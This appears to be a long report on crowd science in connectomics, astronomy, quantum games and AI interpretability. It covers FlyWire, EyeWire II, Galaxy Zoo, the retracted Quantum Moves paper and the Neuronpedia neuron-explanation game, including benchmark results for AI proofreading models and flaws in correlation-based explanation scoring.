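Labelling the fly's cells is closer to feature labelling than tracing is, because it involves looking at something and saying what it is. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (2024) reports that after three months of proofreading in the right optic lobe, FlyWire's organisers encouraged volunteers to name cells when they felt confident. The volunteers had a visual guide to cell types from the scientific literature and identified cells mostly by shape. At first the organisers encouraged them to name a cell's broad family, which is easier than naming its exact type.

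FlyWire allowed any number of these labels per cell instead of forcing them into a single consensus. Dorkenwald and colleagues describe how one person might label a cell as a descending cell (one that sends signals out of the brain), another might recognise exactly which one it is, and a third might add its other names and references. Contributors' names were visible so that others could ask them about a disagreement. The community supplied 133,700 labels for 114,209 cells this way. The drawback is that a cell doesn't always end up with one precise name. But the format kept details that would have been lost in a vote, and many of the contributors were experts on particular regions of the brain.

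### How good was the map?

FlyWire gave up having 5 to 10 people repeat every task. It relied on testing people before they joined and on checking samples of their work afterwards. In the main check, expert proofreaders went over 826 randomly chosen cells again. The reviewers didn't know which cells were in the random sample and which were there because something about them looked suspicious. The researchers compared each cell before and after this review using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

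F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average was 99.2% by volume. This is good evidence that the main branches were right, but weaker evidence about the finest twigs, which take up little volume and contain most of the places where a cell receives signals. Only 44.7% of those receiving sites were attached to a proofread cell. Raising this to 50% would have required proofreading over 700,000 more fragments, and Dorkenwald and colleagues concluded that substantial improvement would have to come from better images and software.

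### Why FlyWire was so much faster

FlyWire announced in 2023 that it had proofread as many cells in four months as EyeWire had in ten years. FlyWire's volunteers alone averaged about 5,400 cells every four months in their first year, while EyeWire's total was just over 6,000 cells after 13 years and 350,000 players. The gap is very large, though it isn't an exact measure of the improvement because fly cells and mouse cells aren't equally hard to trace.

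Better software probably explains most of it. EyeWire's players had to trace each cell through thousands of cubes, including the easy stretches. FlyWire's software could put together much larger parts of a cell by itself, so people could go straight to correcting its mistakes.

Editing whole cells also made those mistakes easier to see. A branch that belongs to a different cell may look plausible inside a small cube but obviously wrong in a view of the entire cell. GrimReaper already had this view in EyeWire, and FlyWire extended it to everyone.

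Selecting experienced volunteers also mattered, partly because it made the other changes practical. Beginners can do a lot of damage if they edit whole cells, so it makes sense to give several of them the same small task and take a vote. The seventeen selected volunteers had long experience of EyeWire and could work alone, so the project no longer needed 5 to 10 people to do each task.

### EyeWire II

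EyeWire's successor also maps the mouse retina, using a block that covers about ten times the area. It opened to FlyWire volunteers in March 2025, and high-ranking EyeWire players were to follow. The June 2026 preprint *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers proofread more than 25,000 of the block's roughly 100,000 cells in 12 months.

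EyeWire II allows a much fairer comparison with the original EyeWire, because both mapped retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the rest of the brain. Thousands of EyeWire volunteers took about a year to map 400 of these cells, at around 9,250 actions per cell. In EyeWire II, the average ganglion cell took 55 edits, about 170 times fewer. Ströh and colleagues credit this to advances in the software, though they acknowledge that the projects' procedures also differed. Some of the reduction may come from no longer having several people do the same work.

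The amount of work left for people now depends heavily on the type of cell:

| Cell type in EyeWire II | Median edits per cell | Median minutes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 0 | 2 |
| Narrow-field amacrine | 14 | 19 |
| Medium-field amacrine | 33 | 34 |
| Wide-field amacrine | 35 | 41 |
| Ganglion | 41 | 39 |

Starburst cells are a kind of amacrine cell, which passes signals sideways within the retina. Bipolar cells were too hard for EyeWire's volunteers in 2014, but a typical one now needs no corrections. Ströh and colleagues estimate that the proofreaders have finished about 35% of the total work but only 25% of the cells, because they have concentrated on the difficult ganglion cells.

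Software now also does much of the naming of cell types. Experts suggested types for some of the cells, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on the rest. Whenever the classifier disagreed with a person's label, an expert looked at the cell again. For bipolar cells, a classifier recovered all 15 known types from the cells' shapes. The researchers could check this result because bipolar cells of one type are spread fairly evenly across the retina, so a wrongly labelled cell tends to sit too close to others with the same label. A large crowd would have added little to this work, which needed a few people who knew the cell types well and a way to find labels worth rechecking.

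Volunteers still contribute to connectomics, but they now make up a small part of a mostly professional workforce. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, credits academic laboratories, paid proofreading teams and a community of citizen scientists.

### Automated proofreading

Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that proofreading is the main cost of making a connectome, even with better software. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025) puts the proofreading of a male fly's brain and nerve cord at 44 person-years, done by 29 experts over three years.

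In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used that project's large record of human decisions to train a neural network. One of the proofreaders' tasks was to look at two neighbouring segments and decide whether to join them. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 of these decisions and tested it on 20,000 others.

In the test, about 20 of every 100 proposed joins were correct. The network could pick out 20 candidates, 18 of them correct, so a person who checked only those 20 would find 90% of the real joins with 20% of the effort. The person would also catch the two wrong ones, so saving time this way wouldn't add errors.

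Huang and colleagues then ran the network without human help on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and it attached 200,000 of them to proofread cells. They had used a manual review of 2,000 proposed attachments to set a threshold at which they expected fewer than 3% to be wrong. A proofreader handles about 200 such fragments a day, so the same work would have taken one person about four years. The attachments raised the share of connections with an identified cell on both sides by 1.3 percentage points. The laboratory would probably never have paid people to do this, so the benefit was mostly a more complete map rather than savings on wages.

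Software can also help while leaving the final decision to a person. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tool that checks possible joins and shows them to a proofreader. The tool cut manual proofreading time by 33.4% in the paper's tests.

General-purpose AI models have also improved at the task, though less than one might expect. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini on pictures of reconstructed cells. The best models answered about 75–85% of questions about split errors correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but they mostly struggled to spot merge errors. Experts were still clearly better.

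In the follow-up, *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains, and used them to train a single vision model specifically for proofreading. The model reached human-level accuracy in all four species, both at correcting split errors and at identifying merge errors.

In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used the same collection to test models that take both images and text (*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*). They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Without extra training, three openly available models scored at or near 50%. On a smaller mouse and fly sample, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 57% and 73%, and a few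 worked examples raised the best score only to 76%.

Training on the human decisions greatly improved the models. The best open model, Gemma 4 12B, reached 95.0% on split errors and 90.9% on merge errors across the full collection. The specialised model from *ConnectomeBench2* scored almost the same, 94.2% and 91.1%, when it used the same kind of image. So general ability was not enough for this job, and the models mainly lacked examples of people doing it.

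Proofreading a cell takes more than human-level accuracy on these questions. In the tests, a model only has to judge whether there is a mistake at a given location, whereas a proofreader also has to find the location. Small error rates also add up. A typical ganglion cell in EyeWire II needs 41 edits, so a system that got 5% of them wrong would leave about two mistakes in the cell. A person can look at the whole cell and notice that something is wrong.

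The proofreading models learned from the proofreaders' own corrections, unlike AlphaFold, which didn't learn from Foldit players. *ConnectomeBench* took its correct answers from the edit histories of FlyWire and a mouse brain project, and FlyWire's history includes the volunteers' edits. Kim and colleagues had predicted in 2014 that the crowd's input would also make the software more capable.

The trained models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar tissue. When Li and colleagues trained models only on mouse and fly images and tested them on other species, the best score on merge errors was 77% for human tissue and 83% for zebrafish. The best scores on split errors were 85% and 89%. Mapping a new species would therefore still benefit from people correcting some cells, both to fix the map and to retrain the software. They might not have to correct many, since Brown and colleagues found signs that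 pretraining on other connectomes and choosing the most useful examples could substantially reduce the number of new human decisions.

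## Why do some crowd science projects succeed and others stall?

Foldit and EyeWire both succeeded, so understanding why crowd projects fail requires looking at others. Galaxy Zoo has kept volunteers busy since 2007 with a much simpler task. Quantum Moves seemed to show that human intuition could beat an algorithm, but that result came into doubt when outsiders examined the algorithm. Participation records show that most volunteers do very little work and that a project depends on the few who come back.

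### Galaxy Zoo

A galaxy's shape holds information about its history, such as whether it has merged with another galaxy. By the 2000s, surveys had photographed far more galaxies than astronomers could sort by eye, so a group at Oxford University asked the public to help. *Turning crowds into communities* (Baudry, Tancoigne and Strasser, 2022) describes how a volunteer looks at a picture centred on a galaxy and answers a few questions, such as whether the galaxy is smooth and, if so, whether it is round or cigar-shaped. Volunteers don't need to know any astronomy, and they can classify each galaxy without reference to the others.

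Galaxy Zoo has usually collected answers from about 40 volunteers per galaxy. If a fraction p of all volunteers would call a galaxy smooth, the fraction among n of them typically misses p by about

√( p(1 − p) / n )

When volunteers are evenly split, the standard error of the vote share is 8 percentage points for 40 people and 22 points for five. More votes reduce this random error but not the mistakes most people share, such as those EyeWire's novices made on starburst cells. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) warns that errors in the crowd's labels could affect the machine classifiers that astronomers train on them.

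Those classifiers now do most of the sorting. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) reports that in one survey, at least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 galaxies, and the researchers used the results to fine-tune a model called Zoobot. For the next 30,676, Zoobot worked alongside the volunteers, quickly retiring plain, smooth galaxies from the queue and leaving the more complicated ones to people. Initial tests suggested it would retire about 77% of galaxies early and make the job about five times faster. It also removed galaxies volunteers were likely to find dull.

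The Euclid space telescope's full survey will contain about 100 million suitable galaxies, whereas all Galaxy Zoo projects in the previous 15 years covered two million at most. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) reports that 9,976 volunteers annotated 114,000 Euclid galaxies to train a model. For 110,000 of these, the researchers asked for only five volunteers per galaxy. With 40 per galaxy, the same effort would have covered fewer than 14,000. The researchers accepted noisier labels in return for a wider variety of galaxies because their main goal was a good model and people will never see most of the galaxies in the survey.

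Galaxy Zoo scaled mostly through software that learned from its volunteers. *Galaxy Morphology Classification via Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) notes that an earlier model trained on their answers had already classified 8.7 million galaxies. Volunteers used to make the catalogue themselves, and they now mainly supply training examples. Some projects also choose those examples carefully. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) describes one that showed galaxies to more volunteers when its model was likely to learn the most from them.

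### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Beta Catchers, a project on Alzheimer's disease, plans to save volunteers' time by asking them about cases that are hard for its software. Volunteers look at microscope images of brain tissue and mark two kinds of damage, cored plaques and a blood vessel condition called CAA. Several people mark each image, and software merges marks that are close together, treating them as the same lesion. A pilot study found that the project needed 30 volunteers per image to match experts.

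*Embedding human judgment in crowd aggregation* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to the step where software merges the crowd's marks. To decide whether two marks belong together, the software uses only the distance between them, not the tissue itself. So it may merge marks on two small neighbouring plaques, or count marks at opposite ends of one large lesion as two lesions.

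The researchers propose that the software should keep handling the easy cases. It would merge marks up to 15 pixels apart, and treat marks as separate if they are at least 30 pixels apart for plaques or 80 for CAA. For pairs in between, a volunteer would look at both marks on the tissue and click "same" or "different". The researchers chose these limits by labelling 300 pairs by hand. The software could settle 99.2% of the plaque pairs and 85.5% of the CAA pairs in the pilot data.

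Michelucci and colleagues project that 10 volunteers per image would then be enough. Random error in the crowd's answer has a variance of about V/m for m volunteers, where V is a constant. If merging mistakes cause two-thirds of it, removing them leaves V/3, and

(V/3) / 10 = V/30

which is the variance that 30 volunteers had before. In a simulation, an image marked by 10 people needed only about five extra "same or different" judgements. Total volunteer time fell from about 30 minutes per image to 10.5.

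The threefold saving is a forecast, because no volunteers had yet tried the new task and the two-thirds figure is an assumption. It also depends on people resolving nearly all the uncertain pairs correctly. But the general idea is sensible, and it would suit feature labelling if software could identify its doubtful labels.

### Eterna and Quantum Moves

In Eterna, players design molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds into shapes. A laboratory then makes and measures them. This gives players a check that doesn't rely on a formula, so a design that exploits a flaw in the computed energy will fail.

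The team behind Quantum Moves, at Aarhus University in Denmark, saw its game as a natural extension of Foldit and Eterna to quantum physics. Some designs for quantum computers require moving single atoms quickly without disturbing them. Optical tweezers, which are focused laser beams, hold the atoms. In the level BringHomeWater, the atom appears as liquid in a well. The player moves a second well to it, picks up the liquid and carries it back to a target as fast as possible without spilling any.

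The game can score each attempt exactly. If ψ is the atom's starting state, U is the combined effect of the player's movements and φ is the target state, the score is the fidelity,

F = |⟨φ|U|ψ⟩|²

which is 1 when the atom ends up exactly as intended. The researchers counted 0.999 as success. Shorter times make the task harder, so they compared methods by the shortest time in which each could succeed.

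*Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015; published in *Nature* in 2016) reported that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. The players were compared mainly with KASS, an algorithm based on the standard Krotov method, which did worse than they did even after 740 million iterations. The team also used the players' solutions to develop a new algorithm, which did better than both the players and KASS.

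Sels (2017) tried a much simpler method in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* The program divides the available time into, say, 40 steps and gives the tweezer a random position at each one. It then visits the steps in random order, tries all 128 allowed positions at each and keeps the best. One sweep takes a few seconds on a laptop, and the program stops when a sweep changes nothing. Most runs had nearly finished after about four sweeps, and the solutions were very good.

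Sels ran the program from 100 random starting points at one very short duration, where no method could do well. The final fidelities all fell between 0.5311 and 0.5364. This helps explain why the game required little human intuition. Foldit players helped by moving proteins out of local minima, but in Sels's test every starting point led to nearly the same result, so there was no poor local optimum to escape.

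*Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (Grønlund, 2019) confirmed this and found that two other standard methods also beat every player. One was Grønlund's own version of the Krotov method, and its success made KASS's poor performance very puzzling. Members of the original team disputed the comparison and suggested that Grønlund had used more advanced tools. Grønlund received their code almost half a year after asking for it and found a bug in it.

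Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, traces the whole problem to one wrong sign. An optimiser of this kind calculates how the fidelity would change if it adjusted each control slightly, and then moves the control in the direction that helps. In simplified form, the update for the tweezer's strength A should be

A → A + η · ∂F/∂A

where η is a small step size. The code had the wrong sign in its formula for the derivative, so it subtracted where it should have added. KASS therefore looked for the worst possible strength and gradually switched off the tweezer that was supposed to carry the atom. It could still manage slow, easy transfers because it adjusted the tweezer's position correctly.

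With the bug, KASS failed at times shorter than 0.29 in the game's units. Grønlund's version of the Krotov method reached 0.18 without tuning. When Grønlund corrected the sign in KASS and ran it from 50 of the original random starting points, it beat all the player solutions. Grønlund also found that the players had all followed one strategy, although the *Nature* paper credited them with two.

*Nature* retracted the paper in July 2020 at its authors' request. They wrote in the retraction notice that the error in the code "means the quantitative results reported are not valid" (quoted in Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*).

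The players had no demonstrated advantage over ordinary software, though accounts still differ on how badly they lost. ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team's own account, says the corrected algorithm was roughly on par with the combined results of players and computers. Grønlund says standard algorithms beat even the method the team derived from its players.

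ScienceAtHome now accepts that the central problem wasn't computationally complex and that the game didn't steer players towards its hardest part. The team is cautiously optimistic that players of a successor, Quantum Moves 2, can add something to algorithms. But the original case shows how easily a crowd can look good when it is compared with a weak baseline. A plot of the tweezer's strength would have revealed the bug. Anyone who tests volunteers on feature labelling should put as much effort into the automated labeller as into the volunteers, because an old model or a bad prompt could also make the volunteers look better than they are.

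### Who does the work

Registration figures greatly overstate the size of a crowd. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni studied all seven projects that started in 2010 on Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo. Volunteers' tasks included searching for planets around other stars and transcribing old ships' logs. The researchers had daily records of every user's time and completed tasks for each project's first 180 days.

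A total of 100,386 users took part, and on average 73% of a project's users never came back after their first day. These one-day users did only 15% of the work. The most active 10% of users did 79% of the work on average, with a range of 71% to 88% across projects. They were only slightly faster than everyone else, so they did more mainly by putting in more hours. They usually weren't faster on their first day, which suggests they gained speed through practice.

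The users still gave 129,540 hours of free labour, worth about $1.55 million at the $12 an hour that American universities typically paid student research assistants. Paying crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the same tasks would have cost almost exactly as much. But Planet Hunters received more than 54,000 of those hours, while the smallest project received about 1,890. Activity usually started high and then declined, with occasional jumps after emails or press coverage.

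These figures make a volunteer effort to label every public feature look much less realistic. The two-year estimate for sixty million features assumed 10,000 volunteer hours a week. Planet Hunters, the most popular of the seven projects, averaged about 2,100 hours a week in its first six months. At that rate, labeling them would take about nine years, even if interest never faded and one opinion per feature were enough. All seven projects together averaged only about 5,000 hours a week.

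Sauermann and Franzoni studied projects that relied mainly on people's interest in the subject, but games have the same pattern. In EyeWire's records from 2012 to 2014, about 1% of players stayed active for more than 30 days in a row, and they did half the tasks.

### Points, ranks and competitions

EyeWire's players mostly said they were there to help. In a 2013 survey, 989 people explained why they played. *An Investigation of Player Motivations in Eyewire, a Gamified Citizen Science Project* (Tinati, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues, 2017) sorted their answers into 18 motives, with up to two per person. Contributing to the project came up 286 times, helping science 262 times and having fun 199 times. Only 12 people mentioned competing with others, three of them as their main reason.

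Players' behaviour suggests that the game features mattered more to them than their survey answers indicated. Players could type commands into the chat to check their statistics or form teams. Among those who used the chat, players who typed commands completed an average of 642 tasks each, compared with 94 for those who didn't. This doesn't prove that seeing statistics made people work harder, since keen players would check them more often anyway. But the survey answers may also be skewed, because people may prefer to say that they play for science rather than for rank.

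EyeWire introduced competitions because interest collapsed about a month after launch. Reeves, West and Simperl (2018), in *A Game Without Competition is Hardly a Game*, interviewed the team and then compared a year of competition days with ordinary days. Players completed an average of 3,504 cubes on ordinary days and 6,301 on days with a small "marathon", in which they worked together to finish a cell within 24 hours.

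Of the 10,296 players who completed at least one cube that year, only 494 took part in any of the 143 competitions. The other players also did more on competition days, but the increase ended when the competition did. Reeves and colleagues aren't sure why activity rose. It may have been the livelier chat, or the emails that advertised the larger competitions.

The study didn't test whether people worked less carefully during competitions, because EyeWire had too few cubes with known correct answers. That is a serious gap for a project that might run similar competitions, since Foldit's players kept designing whatever the score rewarded. Reeves and colleagues also cite earlier research in which competition discouraged people once the leaders were too far ahead to catch.

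Galaxy Zoo shows that a project can do without most of this. Baudry and colleagues report that its platform, Zooniverse, keeps each person's classification count private and doesn't tell people how accurate they are, while EyeWire publishes both points and accuracy. This is partly because EyeWire's task is difficult and players need feedback to learn it.

Volunteers can also care about the results of their work. An EyeWire player once asked the researchers what they had learned from the latest cells, and one answered that they hadn't looked at them yet. A team member recalled how bad this made the player feel. A labelling project that quickly shows volunteers how someone used their labels would probably keep them longer than one that only gives them badges.

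### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for judging a proposed crowd project. A project can succeed without meeting all five, but it must compensate for any it misses.

Volunteers need tasks they can do separately. Galaxy Zoo's images are easy to classify this way, but EyeWire's cubes did not give enough context for volunteers to trace bipolar cells separately. Sauermann and Franzoni expect crowds to struggle with work that requires close coordination, such as proving theorems. In interpretability, labelling single features divides fairly well into separate tasks, while tracing a circuit divides much less well.

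A project also needs a way to check its answers. Eterna can measure molecules in a laboratory, independently of the players' opinions. Galaxy Zoo has no such check and relies on agreement among volunteers, which works reasonably well because the questions are mostly about what a galaxy looks like. Agreement is weaker evidence that a feature label is correct, because people who all see the same few excerpts can all make the same mistake.

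If the task is difficult, people must be able to learn it by doing it. EyeWire players became more accurate as they worked through hundreds of cubes. ScienceAtHome recalls that Quantum Moves players lacked the fine motor skills to solve the tasks perfectly, so an algorithm had to finish their solutions. Feature labellers would need quick, trustworthy feedback to improve, which is hard to provide without known correct answers.

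A project also needs a core of people who stay long enough to become good at a difficult task, not just the thousands whom publicity can bring in for a day. EyeWire had such a core, and its best players went on to FlyWire. Most players of another science game, Citizen Sort, quickly lost interest, according to a case study that Sauermann and Franzoni cite.

Finally, the crowd must do something better or more cheaply than the available software. Foldit players did this in 2010, when they beat Rosetta on some hard proteins, but Quantum Moves players probably never did. The advantage can also disappear, as it did for most of Foldit's prediction work after AlphaFold and for most of Galaxy Zoo's easy images after Zoobot. Volunteers may speed this up by producing training data. Michelucci and colleagues expect that the "same or different" answers in Beta Catchers could eventually train software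 to take over that task. Volunteers who label features would compete with language models from the start.

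## What happened when the public was asked to explain neurons in a game?

Neuronpedia began as a game in which volunteers explained neurons. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This is weak evidence that volunteers explain neurons better than GPT-4, because players could choose neurons that GPT-4 had explained badly, and another AI model did the scoring. The developer closed the game after less than a year to build tools for researchers.

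### From reference site to role-playing game

When OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons in 2023, one reader suggested online that the work could become a crowdsourced game like Foldit. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had recently left a startup, built one that summer. William Saunders, one of the OpenAI researchers, advised him informally. According to Lin, the game's site combined OpenAI's data and code with Neuroscope, researcher Neel Nanda's collection of texts that strongly activate particular neurons.

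Lin started with a plain reference site and had a playable game within three weeks. The first "campaign" covered one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model that was old and tiny by 2023 standards. Lin hoped that millions of people would eventually play every day, like a crossword, and that AI companies would post their new models as campaigns.

Each puzzle was a single neuron. The player saw the texts that activated it most strongly and any existing explanations. They could vote for an explanation, write a new one or skip to the next neuron. The game scored each new explanation and showed whether it beat the best so far. An advanced mode let players enter their own text to see whether the neuron activated.

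Lin later turned this into a role-playing game with pixel art, levels, equipment and leaderboards. Players wrote explanations in "Explain Mode" and checked other people's in "Dig Mode". Digging earned them "Bones", which they could spend in a shop on items such as colourful hats for their character and its pet. Lin also added about 3,000 sparse autoencoder features supplied by three other researchers.

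### Explain, predict, correlate

Lin needed a way to score explanations of neurons that had no known correct answer. He used the method that Bills and colleagues had developed at OpenAI, which tests whether an explanation helps a model predict the neuron's behaviour. It has three steps:

1. An explainer looks at texts with the neuron's activations marked and writes a short explanation. OpenAI used GPT-4 for this, and in the game the players did it.
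2. A second model, the simulator, gets the explanation and some text, but not the real activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the explanation's score.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

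Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 2. The averages are 2.8 and 2.4, so

r = 50.4 / √(60.8 × 57.2) ≈ 0.85

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. The simulator in this example badly underestimated the last token but still scored well, because it found the biggest peak and mostly predicted low values where the neuron was inactive.

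An explanation could help a simulator without making sense to people. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the OpenAI researchers checked for this and found that people tend to prefer higher-scoring explanations. The researchers also used a more demanding test, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test took too many resources to use widely, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

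### Why a poor explanation can score well

An explanation can miss half of what a neuron does and still score well. In the same real activations, the 8 and the 6 could come from two unrelated concepts. If an explanation covered only the first, the simulator might predict 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, which would give a correlation of about 0.75.

Vague explanations can do even better, because of how researchers choose the test texts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost nothing for the simulator to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how this can hide a mistake. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001".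 The mistake only shows up if one of the test texts contains "2001". If a fraction q of all texts do, the chance that at least one of five random texts will is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time. The explanation can get a perfect score even though half of what it describes doesn't activate the neuron.

A more precise explanation can score lower than a vaguer one. Lin gave the example of a neuron that activates most strongly on texts such as "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is something like "cat with a colour before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher because the scoring tended not to account for context. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open AI models, found the same weakness in 2024. Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator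 could mark every "stop" in the text and still get a high correlation.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations that had scored at least 0.8, which put them among the best 0.6%. For each explanation, they generated sentences containing things it described, and they searched a large body of text for things that activated the neuron. Only 64% of what the explanations described activated the neurons, and the explanations covered only 50% of what did. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

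Among these 300 explanations, higher scores were not associated with higher accuracy (the correlation was −0.1). The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's scores were mainly meant to capture a neuron's strongest activations. But it still shows that an explanation can score 0.8 and make many mistakes.

The correlation also measures only when the neuron activates, so players could get a top score without learning anything about what it does to the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested for such effects by swapping neurons' activations between prompts, for example to see whether a "years" neuron affects the model's answer to "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects the explanations implied.

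### Half of them beat GPT-4

During the beta period, players wrote more than 3,000 explanations, and over half beat GPT-4's. By the time the game closed, players had written over 10,000, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

The game showed that volunteers could write explanations that scored higher than GPT-4's on OpenAI's own measure. Most of them probably had no experience of interpretability research, since Lin designed the game for people without technical knowledge. This fits Bills and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans'.

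But Neuronpedia was a game rather than an experiment, so it's hard to interpret the finding that half of players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. The biggest problem is that players chose which neurons to explain. A player who thought GPT-4's explanation was good could just vote for it, and a player who was stumped could skip. So players had most reason to write an explanation when GPT-4's looked wrong and they had a better idea, and it's not very surprising that half of theirs scored higher. The share might have been much lower on a random sample of neurons.

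Players could also see GPT-4's explanation before they wrote their own. The game rejected exact duplicates but allowed small changes, so a player could take GPT-4's answer, adjust the wording and perhaps gain a few hundredths of a point. In a tally of wins, such a gain counts as much as finding a meaning that GPT-4 had missed completely.

GPT-4's explanations were also easy to beat. Bills and colleagues say that the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in one layer of GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as the one in the game. An explanation that beats GPT-4's may therefore still be bad. The comparison is also out of date, because current models write much better explanations than GPT-4 did in 2023.

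Finally, a model scored the explanations, and players' comments on Neuronpedia suggest that they often disagreed with its scores. One complained that the correct answer was ranked very low, and another pointed to an incorrect answer from GPT that scored more points. A player who held the top score on one neuron thought someone else's explanation was better.

Some players responded by tailoring their explanations to the judge. One apologised for "spamming answers" while testing which phrasings scored higher. Another wrote a slightly better answer first but submitted a different one because the first didn't register as beating GPT. Foldit's players had also exploited their score, but Foldit's developers could check designs in a laboratory, while Lin had no equivalent test for explanations.

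In a fairer trial, researchers would choose neurons at random and hide the existing explanations. Several people and a good current model would each explain every neuron, and the researchers would test the explanations on new sentences, including near misses such as "2001". Testing a few hundred neurons this way wouldn't be very expensive.

### What got in the players' way

Many neurons had no good short explanation. Players called them "polysemantic mess" or "all over the place", and several comments amount to giving up. An early tester could see that GPT-4 was wrong to explain one neuron as words expressing personal emotions or feelings, but couldn't come up with a reasonable alternative. Another player guessed that the neuron had something to do with articles and possessives. One researcher suggested a button for marking a neuron as a mess, which would have recorded something useful, since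 "Skip" could mean either that the neuron was incomprehensible or that the player was bored.

Lin considered encouraging answers with "or" in them, such as "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin". These could earn a score for both meanings, but they become unwieldy when a neuron has four or five. The sparse autoencoder features were less polysemantic, but Lin had only a few thousand of them. It was already unclear whether neurons were the right thing to label, and Lin had listed this in the first announcement as one way the project could fail.

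Players also worried about anchoring, meaning that seeing an existing explanation would pull their own answer towards it. One avoided looking at the suggestions before forming an opinion, and asked Lin to hide them until the player clicked. Lin displayed them because players who couldn't see each other's answers would submit many near-duplicates, which would split the vote. If six people voted for "cherry", five for "banana" and four for "bananas", "cherry" would win even though nine of the fifteen voters wanted a banana answer. Lin thought software could detect and merge similar answers, perhaps with GPT-4's help.

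There were too few votes for a consensus. Players had cast just over 500 by the end of the beta period, or about one for every six explanations. Dig Mode did better, and players checked over 2,000 explanations there, but Lin hadn't found time to connect it to the scores in Explain Mode. Dig Mode also couldn't give the writer immediate feedback, because somebody else had to check the explanation first.

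The texts were sometimes unpleasant. About half came from a collection of scraped web pages, and one player complained of being shown what looked like erotica. Lin wanted to filter out neurons with explicit texts, but nearly every neuron had at least one text that was explicit or wrongly flagged as explicit. The filter therefore hid individual texts instead, which removed some of the evidence players needed.

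Cost was probably the most serious practical problem. Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid out of his own savings, so he limited players to three new explanations a day and later raised the limit to ten. The limit most affected the keenest players, who do most of the work in other crowd projects. One said it had cut them off just as they were getting into the game. Another hit it after about 20 puzzles and asked for an exemption for power users. The second player had already noticed that many neurons respond to very specific words or phrases rather than the vague topics GPT-4 tended to suggest.

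The scores were expensive because a simulator has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI later found that simulating five texts took about 24,000 input tokens, while asking a model which of five texts fit the explanation took about 725. This cheaper score could have supported far more play, but EleutherAI published it after the game had closed. At $0.24 per score, scoring one explanation for each of the sixty million features on Neuronpedia in 2025 would have cost about $14 million, even with free labour.

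Lin also found it hard to make the puzzles satisfying, because a neuron may have no right answer and a good answer could get a bad score. A word game like Wordle has a definite solution, so players know when they have won and the result seems fair. One person who enjoyed Neuronpedia admitted there was a realistic chance they would forget about it in a few weeks.

### Why Lin closed it

Lin closed the game in early 2024. He calls it interesting but "not the most impactful use of an interpretability platform", because it addressed one part of a specific research question. He wanted to serve more researchers with a wider range of interests. Joseph Bloom, a researcher who trained sparse autoencoders, helped set the new direction.

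The two had already found a more immediate use for the site, as a place where researchers training sparse autoencoders could inspect and share their results. These researchers needed such a place, and most didn't want to build it themselves. Bloom had released features for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and Lin uploaded more than 3,000 from each layer, with pages for viewing and testing them. The total was over 36,000 features, several times the number of explanations that players ever wrote in the game.

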